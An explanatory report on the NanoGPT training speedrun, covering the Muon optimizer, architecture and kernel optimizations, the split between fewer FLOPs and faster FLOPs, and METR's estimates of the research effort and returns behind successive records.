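| 14 October 2024 | 15:12 | QK-norm, ReLU², zero starting weights |
| 6 November 2024 | 8:12 | Skip connections, logit softcap |
| 19 November 2024 | 5:02 | Longer context with faster attention code |
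| January 2025 | 2:59.5 | Long and short attention windows, several smaller changes |
| October 2025 | 2:20.7 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
| March 2026 | 1:26 | Many changes since October, among them Paired Head Attention and Bigram Hash Embedding |
| May 2026 | 1:21.2 | A learned correction to attention |
| June 2026 | 1:19.7 | – |
| June 2026 | 1:17.5 | Changes found by Recursive's AI system |

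The last time is Recursive's own figure. Wang (2026) gives 77.34 seconds for the same result, and the difference is smaller than the usual errors in comparing machines.

Most of the early speed-up came from training on fewer tokens. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, by early 2025 the speedrun needed 0.73 billion tokens, almost 14 times fewer than Karpathy's run, and training time had fallen 15-fold. The chips were therefore processing only about 10% more tokens per second than at the start. Contestants had sped up the code in many places by then, so other changes must have slowed processing by nearly as much.

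### Muon

Most of a language model's weights are entries in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by one of these matrices to get its output. The gradient for a matrix is another matrix G of the same shape, with one entry per weight.

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, updates each weight separately. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Muon, short for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz", updates each weight matrix as a whole, first computing the momentum and then orthogonalizing it.

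In the first stage, Muon adds each new gradient to a fading sum of the earlier ones:

M ← μM + G

The number μ is slightly below 1. If μ is 0.95, a gradient keeps 60% of its original weight after ten steps and 8% after fifty. Successive gradients add up where they agree, while the random differences between batches partly cancel. Muon uses a variant called Nesterov momentum, which gives the newest gradient extra weight by passing on G + μM.

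The second stage changes the shape of the update. A matrix stretches inputs more in some directions than in others, and the singular value decomposition M = USVᵀ separates these directions. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the corresponding output directions, and S holds the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks each direction.

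An update with singular values of 1 and 0.01 changes a layer a hundred times as much in one direction as in the other. Muon keeps the singular vectors, U and V, but brings all the singular values close to 1, so the layer also learns in directions where the gradient is small.

*Modded-NanoGPT* credits a theoretical argument for this to Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. Suppose an update may change the layer's output by at most η for any input of length 1, so none of the update's singular values may exceed η. To a first approximation, moving in a direction where the gradient has singular value s lowers the loss by s times the distance moved. Moving less than η in any direction gives up some of that reduction, so the best update moves by η in every direction.

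For example, a gradient might have one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.1. A plain gradient step, scaled to stay within the limit, lowers the loss by η × (1² + 100 × 0.1²) = 2η. An even update lowers it by η × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 11η. This calculation covers one small step with an exact gradient, and real gradients are noisy, so only experiments can show how much shorter a whole run gets.

Calculating U, S and V directly would take too long to do at every step. Muon gets nearly the same result from matrix multiplications alone, which GPUs do very fast. It first divides the update by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then applies the following rule five times:

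X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750, c = 2.0315

If X = USVᵀ, then XXᵀ = US²Uᵀ, because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1. Then (XXᵀ)X = US³Vᵀ and (XXᵀ)²X = US⁵Vᵀ. Each round therefore leaves U and V unchanged and turns every singular value s into a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵.

When s is small, s³ and s⁵ are tiny, so s grows about 3.4-fold per round. When s is near 1, the negative middle term stops the growth. Here is what happens to four singular values:

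| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

The largest of these values starts out 500 times the smallest and ends up only 1.6 times as large.

None of the singular values settles at exactly 1, because a + b + c is about 0.70, so a value of 1 drops to 0.70 in the next round. With Muon's coefficients, the values end up moving between 0.68 and 1.13. Jordan and his collaborators accepted this in exchange for speed. A standard rule of the same kind, (15s − 10s³ + 3s⁵)/8, does settle at 1, but it raises small values less than twofold per round and so needs more rounds. The developers found that the spread in Muon's values hardly mattered, and a later record supports this. In September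 2025 a contestant replaced the rule with a more accurate one called Polar Express, and the time fell by only 0.4 seconds.

Finally, the optimizer multiplies the evened-out matrix by a step size and subtracts the result from the weights. Muon updates only the matrices inside the layers this way. An optimizer from the Adam family updates the tables that represent tokens and the parameters that are single numbers.

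Muon adds little arithmetic. For a matrix with n rows and at least as many columns m, five rounds take at most 30n²m FLOPs. Training that matrix on a batch of B tokens already takes about 6nmB FLOPs, so Muon adds at most about 5n/B of that. An early version of the speedrun with Muon, described in *Modded-NanoGPT*, trained on 2.67 billion tokens in 5,100 steps, or about 520,000 tokens per step. With n = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, Muon adds at most about 0.7%.

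The first record with Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a 1.26-fold speed-up. It is the only one of the first 41 records without a published log. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) claims that the optimizer improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. Elsewhere, Jordan and colleagues put the gain in sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text, at more than 30%, while *Modded-NanoGPT* puts it at about 50%. All these figures come from Muon's own developers. However, the optimizer track also suggests a gain, since its Muon starting point takes 38% fewer steps than its AdamW one.

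Several of Muon's details came from even shorter training runs. Jordan had been competing to train a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 data set as fast as possible, and there he learned by trial to apply the momentum first and to use these coefficients. Muon cut the record for that task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on a single A100. Very short runs thus produced an improvement that then shortened longer ones, although the ideas came from people.

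### Changes to the model

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has an attention part, which collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts add their results to the list. After the last layer, the output head turns the list into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the logits into probabilities.

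Attention determines how much each earlier token affects the current one. It calculates three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with each earlier token's key, and the better they match, the more of that token's value it uses. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values.

Contestants changed nearly every piece of this design. Many records bundle several changes, so the savings below often belong to the whole bundle:

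| Change | Time before (minutes) | Time after (minutes) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary positions, tuned learning rate | 45 | 31.4 | 13.6 minutes |
| QK-norm, ReLU², zero starting weights, padded vocabulary | 22.3 | 15.2 | 7.1 minutes |
| Separate tables for input and output tokens | 12.0 | 10.8 | 1.2 minutes |
| Value and embedding skip connections, logit softcap, momentum warmup | 10.8 | 8.2 | 2.6 minutes |
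| U-net skip connections, doubled learning rate | 7.8 | 7.2 | 36 seconds |
| Value embeddings | 4.66 | 4.41 | 15 seconds |
| Lower logit softcap | 3.57 | 3.40 | 10 seconds |
| Smaller batches | 2.992 | 2.933 | 3.5 seconds |
| Batches aligned with documents, longer cooldown | 2.896 | 2.863 | 2 seconds |
| Smear | 2.565 | 2.547 | 1 second |
| Backout, retuned settings | 2.447 | 2.358 | 5 seconds |

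Rotary positions encode where each token is in the text. The original GPT-2 learns a separate list of numbers for every position and adds it to the token's embedding. The rotary method instead splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Enhancements for Large Language Models* gives the angle for pair d at position m as m × 10,000^(−2d/D), where D is the model's dimension. If two tokens both move 100 places along, their matching arrows turn by the same extra angle, so the match between one token's query and the other's key stays the same. The model can therefore learn a pattern such as "look two words back" once and use it at any position.

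QK-norm scales every query and key to a standard length before comparing them. The scores then depend only on direction, so they cannot grow out of control during training, which allows larger update steps.

ReLU² is a function in the feed-forward part of the model that turns x into max(0, x)². Negative numbers become zero, 0.5 becomes 0.25 and 3 becomes 9, so large values grow relative to small ones. It is used because models with it reach a lower loss in experiments. In the same record, certain weights also start at zero, so each layer adds nothing at first and begins to contribute gradually.

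Skip connections carry information past some of the layers. Each layer adds to the running list, and after several layers the original token can be hard to make out. An embedding skip connection feeds the original embedding back in at every layer. The U-net pattern, which comes from image models, links early layers directly to late ones. These links started at full strength until September 2025, when a record-setting run reduced the starting strength to 0.18. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains that the model then trains worse at first but ends up better, because it learns to make more use of its deeper layers, and puts the saving at about a second.

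Value embeddings are extra tables that store a learned list of numbers for each token. The model mixes these numbers into the values in attention. Looking up a list takes almost no arithmetic, however large the table is. A table for 50,000 tokens with 768 numbers each adds about 38 million parameters, nearly a third of the original model's size. The speedrun sets a target loss but doesn't limit the number of parameters, so contestants can use more memory to save training time, and the fast models are no longer the same as Karpathy's.

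Bigram Hash Embedding, from record 62, takes this further by giving the model information about pairs of consecutive tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, too many for a table with a row for each. Instead, a hash function, a fixed calculation whose results look random, assigns every pair to one of a limited number of rows. The model adds that row's learned numbers to its running list at each layer. Unrelated pairs sometimes share a row, but the model can still learn common word fragments and phrases without using attention to recognize them. METR describes the technique as a combination of hash embeddings from 2017 and ideas from Engram, a design by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

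Smear adds a small part of the previous token's embedding to the current token's, about 7% on average after training. This gives the model another way to use the previous token, and it takes little compute. Without it, attention heads often end up looking only at the previous token, which wastes a compute-intensive operation.

Just before the model predicts the next token, Backout lets it subtract part of what the early layers wrote to the running list. Later layers need that information, but the output head reads the whole list, including material that doesn't help it choose the next token. During training, the model learned to subtract about half. The contestant attributes about 2 of the 5 seconds saved in this record to Backout.

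Paired Head Attention, from record 58, groups attention heads in pairs and lets each head also use its partner's keys and values. Each head can then use two different descriptions of every earlier token. METR found no clear precedent for this technique in earlier research.

The logit softcap limits how confident the model can be. It replaces each logit z with c × tanh(z/c), which is close to z for small values but never exceeds c. With c = 15, a logit of 5 becomes 4.8 and a logit of 30 becomes 14.5. In January 2025 a contestant saved 10 seconds, a large gain, by lowering c from 30 to 15.

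### Learning rate, batches and data

The learning rate determines how far the weights move in each step. Large steps make fast progress early on but overshoot near the end, so contestants reduce the learning rate over the last part of training, known as the cooldown. They have adjusted this schedule many times. One record doubled the learning rate, another let it fall to a tenth of its peak instead of to zero, and a third extended the cooldown to 45% of the run. Some of these adjustments were possible only because other changes had made training more stable, which allows larger steps.

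Batch size involves a similar choice. Smaller batches allow more steps for the same amount of text, but their gradients are noisier. The noise matters less early in training, when even noisy gradients point roughly the right way, so Record 46 increases the batch size in three phases.

Different weights can also benefit from different batch sizes. Since September 2025, the speedrun has used Muon to update most matrices every step, but has updated the token tables and the output head only every second step, using the combined gradients from both steps. This also halves how often the chips exchange the large gradients for these tables. The contestant estimates that the change saves 4 seconds, but the record fell by only 1.7 seconds. Figures for the time saved by individual changes are rough, especially when a contestant retunes other settings at the same time.

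The choice of text within a batch also matters. Some FineWeb documents are up to 70,000 tokens long, so one document could fill a quarter of a batch. Because all that text covers the same subject, it makes the gradient less representative. Contestants rearranged the batches so that each chip gets the beginnings of at least 16 documents, with at most 2,048 tokens from each. Every step then draws on at least 128 documents, and the model no longer has to predict text that starts in the middle of an article.

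### Failed attempts behind a 0.6-second record

The list of records leaves out the ideas that didn't work. In May 2026 three students at Yale University cut the time from about 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. They had tried a couple of dozen changes, and most made things worse.

They first ran each idea once, which was enough to reject about a third. They ran the others eight times, because the final loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, as large as many of the effects they were looking for.

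Several newer optimizers failed because they keep slow averages of past gradients that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, and the whole schedule had only 1,440. New learning-rate schedules did no better than the old one, which contestants had tuned by hand for a long time. Training on shorter stretches of text first should have saved about 3 seconds, but each change of length forced the software to recompile the code, which took more time than the shorter text saved. One replacement for the model's normalization made training break down completely. Halving the width of the feed-forward part saved about 13 seconds but raised the loss by 0.04, roughly ten times as much as stopping 30 steps early would.

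The idea that worked came from a method called exclusive self-attention. When a token collects information through attention, it also gets back part of its own value, which the running list already contains. The method removes that part from the attention output y:

y ← y − (y · v)v

Here v is the token's own value, scaled to length 1. The students first applied the correction at full strength in three layers, and the average loss was 3.2816, just above the target. They then let the model learn how much to remove for each head, starting from zero. The learned strengths in one run ranged from 0.08 to 0.96, so a single fixed strength had been a poor fit. With the correction in six layers, which added only 36 parameters, the loss fell to about 3.275.

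A lower loss doesn't count in the speedrun, so the students used it to train for 30 fewer steps. They measured the result on a machine with eight H200 chips, a newer type than the official H100:

| Version | Steps | Time (seconds) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 1,440 | 80.40 | 3.2794 |
| Previous record with fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.76 | 3.2832 |
| With the correction | 1,410 | 79.85 | 3.2787 |

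The shorter schedule saved 1.64 seconds, but the correction took 1.09 seconds, leaving a net gain of 0.55 seconds. On a machine with H100s, the net gain was 0.69 seconds.

The students concluded that it is easier to add something to the speedrun than to replace part of it, because a replacement has to beat a component that contestants have tuned for months. An addition that starts at zero only has to save slightly more time than it adds.

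## NanoGPT speed-ups that make each training step faster

According to the Yale students' measurements, a training step took about 55 milliseconds near the end of a speedrun in May 2026. A run had roughly 1,440 steps, so cutting one millisecond from each would have shortened it by 1.4 seconds, more than twice the time the students saved with their correction to attention.

The table lists seven early records in which faster training steps account for much of the gain. The times come from Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, a February 2025 copy of the contest's page. Some records combine several changes.

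| Change | Time before (minutes) | Time after (minutes) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon's work shared among the chips | 15.2 | 13.1 | 14% |
| New version of PyTorch | 13.1 | 12.0 | 8% |
| 16-bit numbers between layers | 8.2 | 7.8 | 5% |
| FlexAttention with longer text sequences | 7.2 | 5.03 | 30% |
| Attention windows that widen during training | 5.03 | 4.66 | 7% |
| 8-bit output head, shifted logits, higher final learning rate | 3.4 | 3.142 | 8% |
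| Merged attention matrices, long and short windows, batched Muon, other settings | 3.142 | 2.992 | 5% |

Contestants write their training code with PyTorch, a free software library. Its developers had made it faster, so one contestant saved more than a minute just by upgrading.

### Attention windows

If attention compares every token in a text of T tokens with itself and all earlier tokens, it makes T(T + 1)/2 comparisons. For 65,536 tokens, that is 2.1 billion.

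Until November 2024, the speedrun avoided this by cutting the text into pieces of 1,024 tokens. Each token could look back only to the start of its piece, so it had about 512 tokens of context on average. Record 12 switched to sequences of about 64,000 tokens and to FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool for restricting which tokens attention compares.

With FlexAttention, a programmer writes a short rule, such as "same document, at most 1,024 tokens back". The software divides all possible comparisons between tokens into blocks and skips every block that the rule excludes entirely. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a sequence of 65,536 tokens needs about 67 million comparisons instead of 2.1 billion, or 1/32 as many. A simpler program would save no time, because it would calculate all 2.1 billion and then discard most of them.

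The record fell 30%, from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. METR classes this as a shallow contribution because the contestant essentially moved the code to a new library, although the library is sophisticated. Some of the gain probably came from needing fewer training steps, because the model could now use more of the preceding text at most positions, which makes the next token easier to predict.

Contestants then made the windows narrow at the start of training and widened them later. By October 2025, eight of the ten attention layers had short windows and two had long ones, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The last column below shows what share of the comparisons remains in a document of 2,048 tokens, the longest allowed in training at the time:

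| Part of the run | Short window (tokens) | Long window (tokens) | Comparisons left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 128 | 384 | 16% |
| Second third | 384 | 896 | 41% |
| Last third | 640 | 1,408 | 60% |
| Validation | 768 | 2,560 | – |

The saving in total arithmetic is smaller, because the windows don't reduce the multiplications by weight matrices in attention and the feed-forward part. In a model of width d, comparing a token with n others takes about 4nd FLOPs, half for matching queries with keys and half for adding up the values. Multiplying by the layer's weight matrices takes 24d² FLOPs. The ratio is n/(6d), or n/4,608 for a width of 768. Without windows, n averages 1,024 in such a document, so the comparisons add 22% to the layer's other arithmetic. In the first third of the run, the windows reduce this to about 4%.

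The final widening happens after training, so it improves the predictions without adding any training steps. The contestant who introduced it had examined how the model perfectly predicted an odd web address the second time it appeared. The long windows were mainly good at finding similar material wherever it was, and they still worked when widened well beyond the size used in training. The contestant estimates that the whole window schedule saves about 4 seconds.

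### Fewer trips to memory

An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOPs per second on 16-bit numbers, but can move only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to or from its main memory. In the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number, the chip could do nearly 600 FLOPs. A large matrix multiplication uses each number many times, so the chip can stay busy. Many other operations do only a little arithmetic on each number, so the chip spends most of their running time waiting for memory.

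Fusing kernels speeds up the logit softcap, c × tanh(z/c). In autumn 2025 each chip processed 32,768 tokens per step, which gives 1.6 billion logits with a vocabulary of 50,000. In a 16-bit format they take up 3.3 gigabytes, so reading or writing all of them once takes about a millisecond. If separate kernels do the division, the tanh and the multiplication, each one reads and writes every logit, and the softcap takes 6 milliseconds. A fused kernel does the same number of FLOPs but reads and writes each logit only once, so it takes 2 milliseconds. This saves 4 seconds over 1,000 steps.

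PyTorch's compiler does much of this fusing automatically. According to a guide to NanoGPT on Mintlify, turning the compiler on reduces the time per step from about 250 to 135 milliseconds. Contestants write kernels by hand where the compiler's code could be faster. Record 60, which METR credits to an AI system and a human co-contributor, fused the softcap with the loss calculation.

Attention is harder to fuse. Each earlier token's value gets a weight proportional to e^s, where s is the score for how well query and key match, and the weights have to add up to 1. This seems to require all the scores at once, about 4 million per attention head for a document of 2,048 tokens if the program fills in the whole square of scores. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, avoids storing them by working through the earlier tokens in blocks. For each token it keeps the largest score so far (m), a running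 sum of weights (ℓ) and a running sum of weighted values (o). For a new block with scores s_j and values v_j, it calculates:

m′ = max(m, largest s_j)

ℓ′ = e^(m−m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(s_j−m′)

o′ = e^(m−m′) × o + Σ e^(s_j−m′) × v_j

After the last block, o/ℓ equals the result of ordinary attention, apart from rounding. The scores stay in the small, fast memory next to the chip's arithmetic units. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the first version of FlashAttention apparently made some training setups three times as fast and sped up others by less.

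FlashAttention 3 was designed for the H100 and, in its developers' tests, reached up to 85% of the chip's peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic. The speedrun replaced FlexAttention with it in record 29, in 2025, which saved about 3 seconds.

Another hand-written kernel speeds up Muon, which multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. The result is symmetric, so the kernel calculates one half and copies it to the other. This saves about a second.

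Some savings have no firm explanation. The model has fewer than 100 individual numbers that set the strength of its connections, and the running time changed noticeably depending on whether it had 56, 64 or 72 of them. The contestant tentatively attributes this to GPUs reading four values at a time. Splitting 64 numbers among eight GPUs gives each one eight, a multiple of four, while 56 or 72 would give each one seven or nine. The contestant credits the switch to 64 with saving about 1.5 seconds.

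### Shorter numbers

Using fewer bits per number speeds up memory transfers and arithmetic, and going from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H100's peak arithmetic rate. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the software has to scale the numbers to fit the range, and rounding errors grow.

Contestants therefore choose a number format for each part of the model separately. The output head was a good candidate for 8 bits because it is large. In the original model it has about 38 million weights, compared with 85 million in all the layers combined, so it accounts for 31% of the arithmetic with weight matrices. Doubling the speed of that part would save at most about 15% of the run. The record with the 8-bit head was 8% faster than the one before, partly because of other changes it included.

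In 2025, contestants also moved the loss calculation and the rotary position terms to 16 bits, which saved about half a second. They kept the stored attention and feed-forward weights at 32 bits because rounding those raised the loss more.

### Keeping eight chips busy

Each chip calculates a gradient from its own eighth of the batch, and the chips then have to combine their results. Muon complicates this because it needs the complete gradient of a matrix on one chip.

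At first, each of the eight chips evened out every matrix, duplicating the others' work. In record 6, each chip handled only a share of the matrices. Muon's arithmetic, done once, is at most 0.7% of the training arithmetic at the batch size used then, but repeating it on all eight chips added at most 6% to each chip's work. The record time fell by 14%, more than the extra arithmetic alone would explain, so Muon's multiplications probably ran well below the chips' peak rate.

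The exchange works best when the matrices come in groups of eight, all the same size, with one for each chip. Otherwise the software has to pad the group with dummy matrices. Contestants avoided most of this padding by storing each layer's four attention matrices as one block the size of a feed-forward matrix, which saved about 1.5 seconds.

The chips can also exchange results while they calculate. They compute gradients from the last layer back to the first, so they can send the last layer's gradients while they work on earlier layers. If a step needs 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and 10 of communication, overlapping the two perfectly would cut the step from 60 milliseconds to 50. In practice the overlap is imperfect, because the first layer's gradients aren't ready to send until the arithmetic is finished.

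CPUs must prepare the training text fast enough that the GPUs never wait for it. Batches now start at the beginnings of documents, so the software must first find where documents begin. It indexes only part of the first file before training starts, while a parallel process indexes the rest in time for the fifth step. It also loads the next file in the background. These changes saved about 1.5 seconds. In 2026 trials, METR found that an AI agent could still save an estimated 0.4%, or a third of a second, by rewriting this code.

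### Fewer FLOPs or faster FLOPs

On fixed chips, a speed-up comes from doing fewer FLOPs or from doing them faster, and the two factors multiply. In 2026, Hans Gundlach, who studies progress in AI algorithms, tried to separate them by having AI models estimate how many tokens and FLOPs each record used. He estimated that contestants increased FLOPs per second only about 1.1-fold between 2024 and 2026, and that nearly all of the roughly 30-fold speed-up came from doing fewer FLOPs. That matches the small rise in tokens processed per second by early 2025.

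The net gain is so small despite all the faster kernels because some speed-ups only offset time that other changes had added. For example, sharing Muon's arithmetic among the chips saved two minutes that using Muon had added.

The division also depends on how one classifies attention windows. They reduce the number of comparisons, so they count as a saving in FLOPs, but they save time only with a kernel that skips the excluded blocks. Muon's symmetric multiplication is similar, because its faster kernel works by halving the FLOPs. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates savings that add up to 28 seconds and attributes 9 of them to engineering. It puts the 4 seconds from attention windows in the other group.

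Parker Whitfill attributes more of the speed-up to faster arithmetic. He compares the speedrun with the original 2019 GPT-2 and finds a 707-fold speed-up on fixed hardware, a figure METR cites. According to METR, he and Gundlach find similar yearly savings in FLOPs, about 1.6- to 1.7-fold. Over seven years, those savings would compound to 27- to 41-fold, so the remaining 17- to 26-fold would come from doing the FLOPs faster.

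Much of the disagreement comes from the different starting points. Whitfill's figure includes the gains from adopting 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention. An H100 does 16-bit matrix arithmetic about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the number format alone could explain most of that figure. Karpathy's 2024 program already had both improvements, so neither counts as a gain in the contest.

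Gundlach also roughly estimated the gain for the years before the contest, using the largest GPT-2 model. Training it cost $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019 and $672 in Karpathy's 2024 version. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer FLOPs, which leaves a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 for better use of the chips. This is far below the figure implied by Whitfill's work, partly because Gundlach compares the 2019 and 2024 chips by their peak rates, which already assume short number formats. He warns that the inputs could easily be off by a factor of four, so the true gain could be anything from negligible to fairly large.

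### The ceiling on utilization

Karpathy's starting run used about 35% of its GPUs' peak speed, which left the contestants room to make training faster. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so the run needed 6 × 124 million × 10 billion, or 7.4 × 10^18 FLOPs. In the 45 minutes it took, its eight H100s could have done about 2.1 × 10^19 FLOPs in 16-bit arithmetic. The share used is slightly higher if attention's comparisons between tokens are counted.

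Using the chips perfectly would have made the same arithmetic 2.9 times as fast, cutting the time to about 16 minutes. Doing everything in 8 bits could have halved that, if the model still reached the target. Faster kernels alone could not have brought Karpathy's recipe near the present record of under 80 seconds.

Large training runs show how hard it is even to approach the ceiling. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, argues that utilization in such runs has varied by less than a factor of two over six years. It criticizes Byrnes's 20-fold estimate for optimization, but he now measures that gain from a hasty first version of the code, so the estimate is compatible with much smaller changes among well-run projects.

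Reaching a loss of 3.28 must take some minimum number of FLOPs, but nobody knows what it is. If software is to keep shortening experiments by large factors on the same chips, most of the gains will have to come from doing fewer FLOPs.

### Fixed overheads in very short runs

Contestants saved about 1.5 seconds on data loading at the start of training. A delay of that length would have been less than 0.1% of Karpathy's 45-minute run, but it is 2% of a 77.5-second run. As runs get shorter, contestants gain relatively more by cutting such delays, but these gains are a poor measure of how fast a model learns.

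Compilation, which the official times leave out, matters even more. If it still takes around 7 minutes, a researcher running new code for the first time waits more than five times as long for compilation as for training. Making training 10% faster would then shorten the total wait by only 1.6%.

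## Whether each further speed-up costs more effort

Contestants took less than eight months to make the speedrun's training 15 times as fast, and then another 14 months to double that speed. If speed-ups keep getting harder to find, a loop in which each one helps researchers find the next will soon slow down. But early contestants may have used speed-ups that other researchers had already found, and calendar time doesn't measure how many hours anyone worked.

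### The returns equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a simple equation for how research effort turns into progress. METR applies it to the speedrun in this form:

(dA/dt)/A = R × A^(−β)

A is efficiency, measured as training speed relative to Karpathy's starting run. The left side is the growth rate of A, and R is the research effort per month, in suitable units. The parameter β describes how quickly savings get harder to find. If β is 0, an hour of work yields the same percentage gain at any level of efficiency. If β is 1, a 1% gain takes twice as many hours once efficiency has doubled, and if β is 2, it takes four times as many.

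Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up the effort since the start, when A was 1, gives:

total effort = (A^β − 1)/β

Once A is large, the 1 hardly matters, and doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/β). The exponent 1/β is the returns parameter, r. Doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 41% more efficient if r is 0.5.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a more general version, in which effort is raised to a power λ and r is λ/β. Whitfill and Wu's formula has the same λ, which allows for duplicated work, and its φ is 1 − β. Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is therefore equivalent to r exceeding 1.

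The threshold applies when AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, as Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains. Effort then grows in proportion to A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. With λ = 1, the growth rate is proportional to A × A^(−β), or A^(1−β). It rises as A rises if β is below 1, and falls if β is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−1) times as long as the one before:

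| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years for ten doublings, if the first takes one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1,023 |

In the top two rows, the equation gives an unlimited number of doublings within 3.4 and 7.7 years, respectively. Small differences in r near 1 therefore greatly change the result. Epoch AI warns that if experiments also limit progress, this calculation makes an explosion look more likely than it is.

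### The pace of the records

The record times give the following pace:

| Period | Time at start and end | Halvings | Months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45:00 to 2:59.5 | 3.9 | 2 |
| January to October 2025 | 2:59.5 to 2:20.7 | 0.35 | 26 |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 2:20.7 to 1:26 | 0.71 | 7 |
| March to June 2026 | 1:26 to 1:17.5 | 0.15 | 20 |

Over the whole period from January 2025 to March 2026, halving the time took about 13 months, more than six times as long as before. But the pace picked up sharply in late 2025. This could not have happened if effort had stayed constant and savings had only got harder to find, so either contestants put in more work or someone opened up a new source of savings. The last row covers only three months, which is too short to show a trend.

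### Catching up with known research

The starting run used GPT-2's design, from 2019. By May 2024, researchers had published five years of improvements to it, which contestants could take from papers and free software.

In April 2026 METR used an AI coding tool to help sort 77 records by where their main idea came from. METR counted an idea as imported if a contestant applied a published technique directly, as adapted if the contestant changed it substantially, and as invented if it originated in the speedrun. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the 31-fold speed-up of the whole period.

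Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. Its record made training 1.26 times as fast, so all the later inventions together contributed a factor of only about 1.3. Training has become about 2.1 times as fast since January 2025, which means borrowed and adapted ideas still contributed more than new ones. But a third of the later records were inventions, so contestants increasingly had to come up with ideas themselves.

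This explains much of the early drop. Contestants used up speed-ups that other people had taken years to find, so the two-month halving time mostly measures how fast they could combine known ideas in one program, and is only weak evidence of how fast anyone can find new ones.

Gundlach's rate of about 1.6-fold a year is less affected by this distortion because it is measured from 2019. At that rate, the FLOPs needed to train a GPT-2-style model halve every 18 months. Since January 2025, the speedrun's training time has fallen about 1.9-fold a year, which is not far above Gundlach's rate.

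The 1.6-fold figure is an average, and progress may have been uneven. Gundlach and his colleagues also measured the effects of individual algorithms in separate experiments. Those results predict a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while his yearly rate implies a 6.8-fold gain. He suspects that part of the gap comes from speedrun tricks that work only on small models or only for this contest, but he also thinks the experiments probably missed some innovations.

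### How many hours a 1% gain takes

Estimating β requires knowing how many hours of work went into each record, but nobody logged them. In July 2026, METR made an estimate from two sources.

METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records, and asked how long they had worked on six of them:

| Record | Gain in speed | Hours | Hours per 1% | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
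| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 | Studying the model's behavior, mostly failed ideas |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 | Tuning a method from a paper |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 | Tuning a one-line change |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 | Reading about batch size, then tuning |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 | Reworking and tuning an old idea |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 | Trying about 30 ideas |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | 14 | |

Both contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Their tools and intuition improved with experience, but fewer ideas were left, and they thought the two effects roughly cancelled out. Each had spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one of them said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". That makes sense when an experiment takes a few minutes, but it is weak evidence about what limits laboratories whose experiments take days.

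For the other records, METR used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed, including time spent on dead ends. METR gave the model the code changes, the discussion around them and the timing logs. Its estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. Its total for the six records above was lower than the contributors' total, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58 to match the contributors' figures.

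The corrected total is about 1,650 hours of work from May 2024 to April 2026, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Before about record 19, in January 2025, a 1% speed-up cost around $200. Afterwards it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours. At these rates, halving the training time took about 90 hours in the early period and about 1,100 in the later one.

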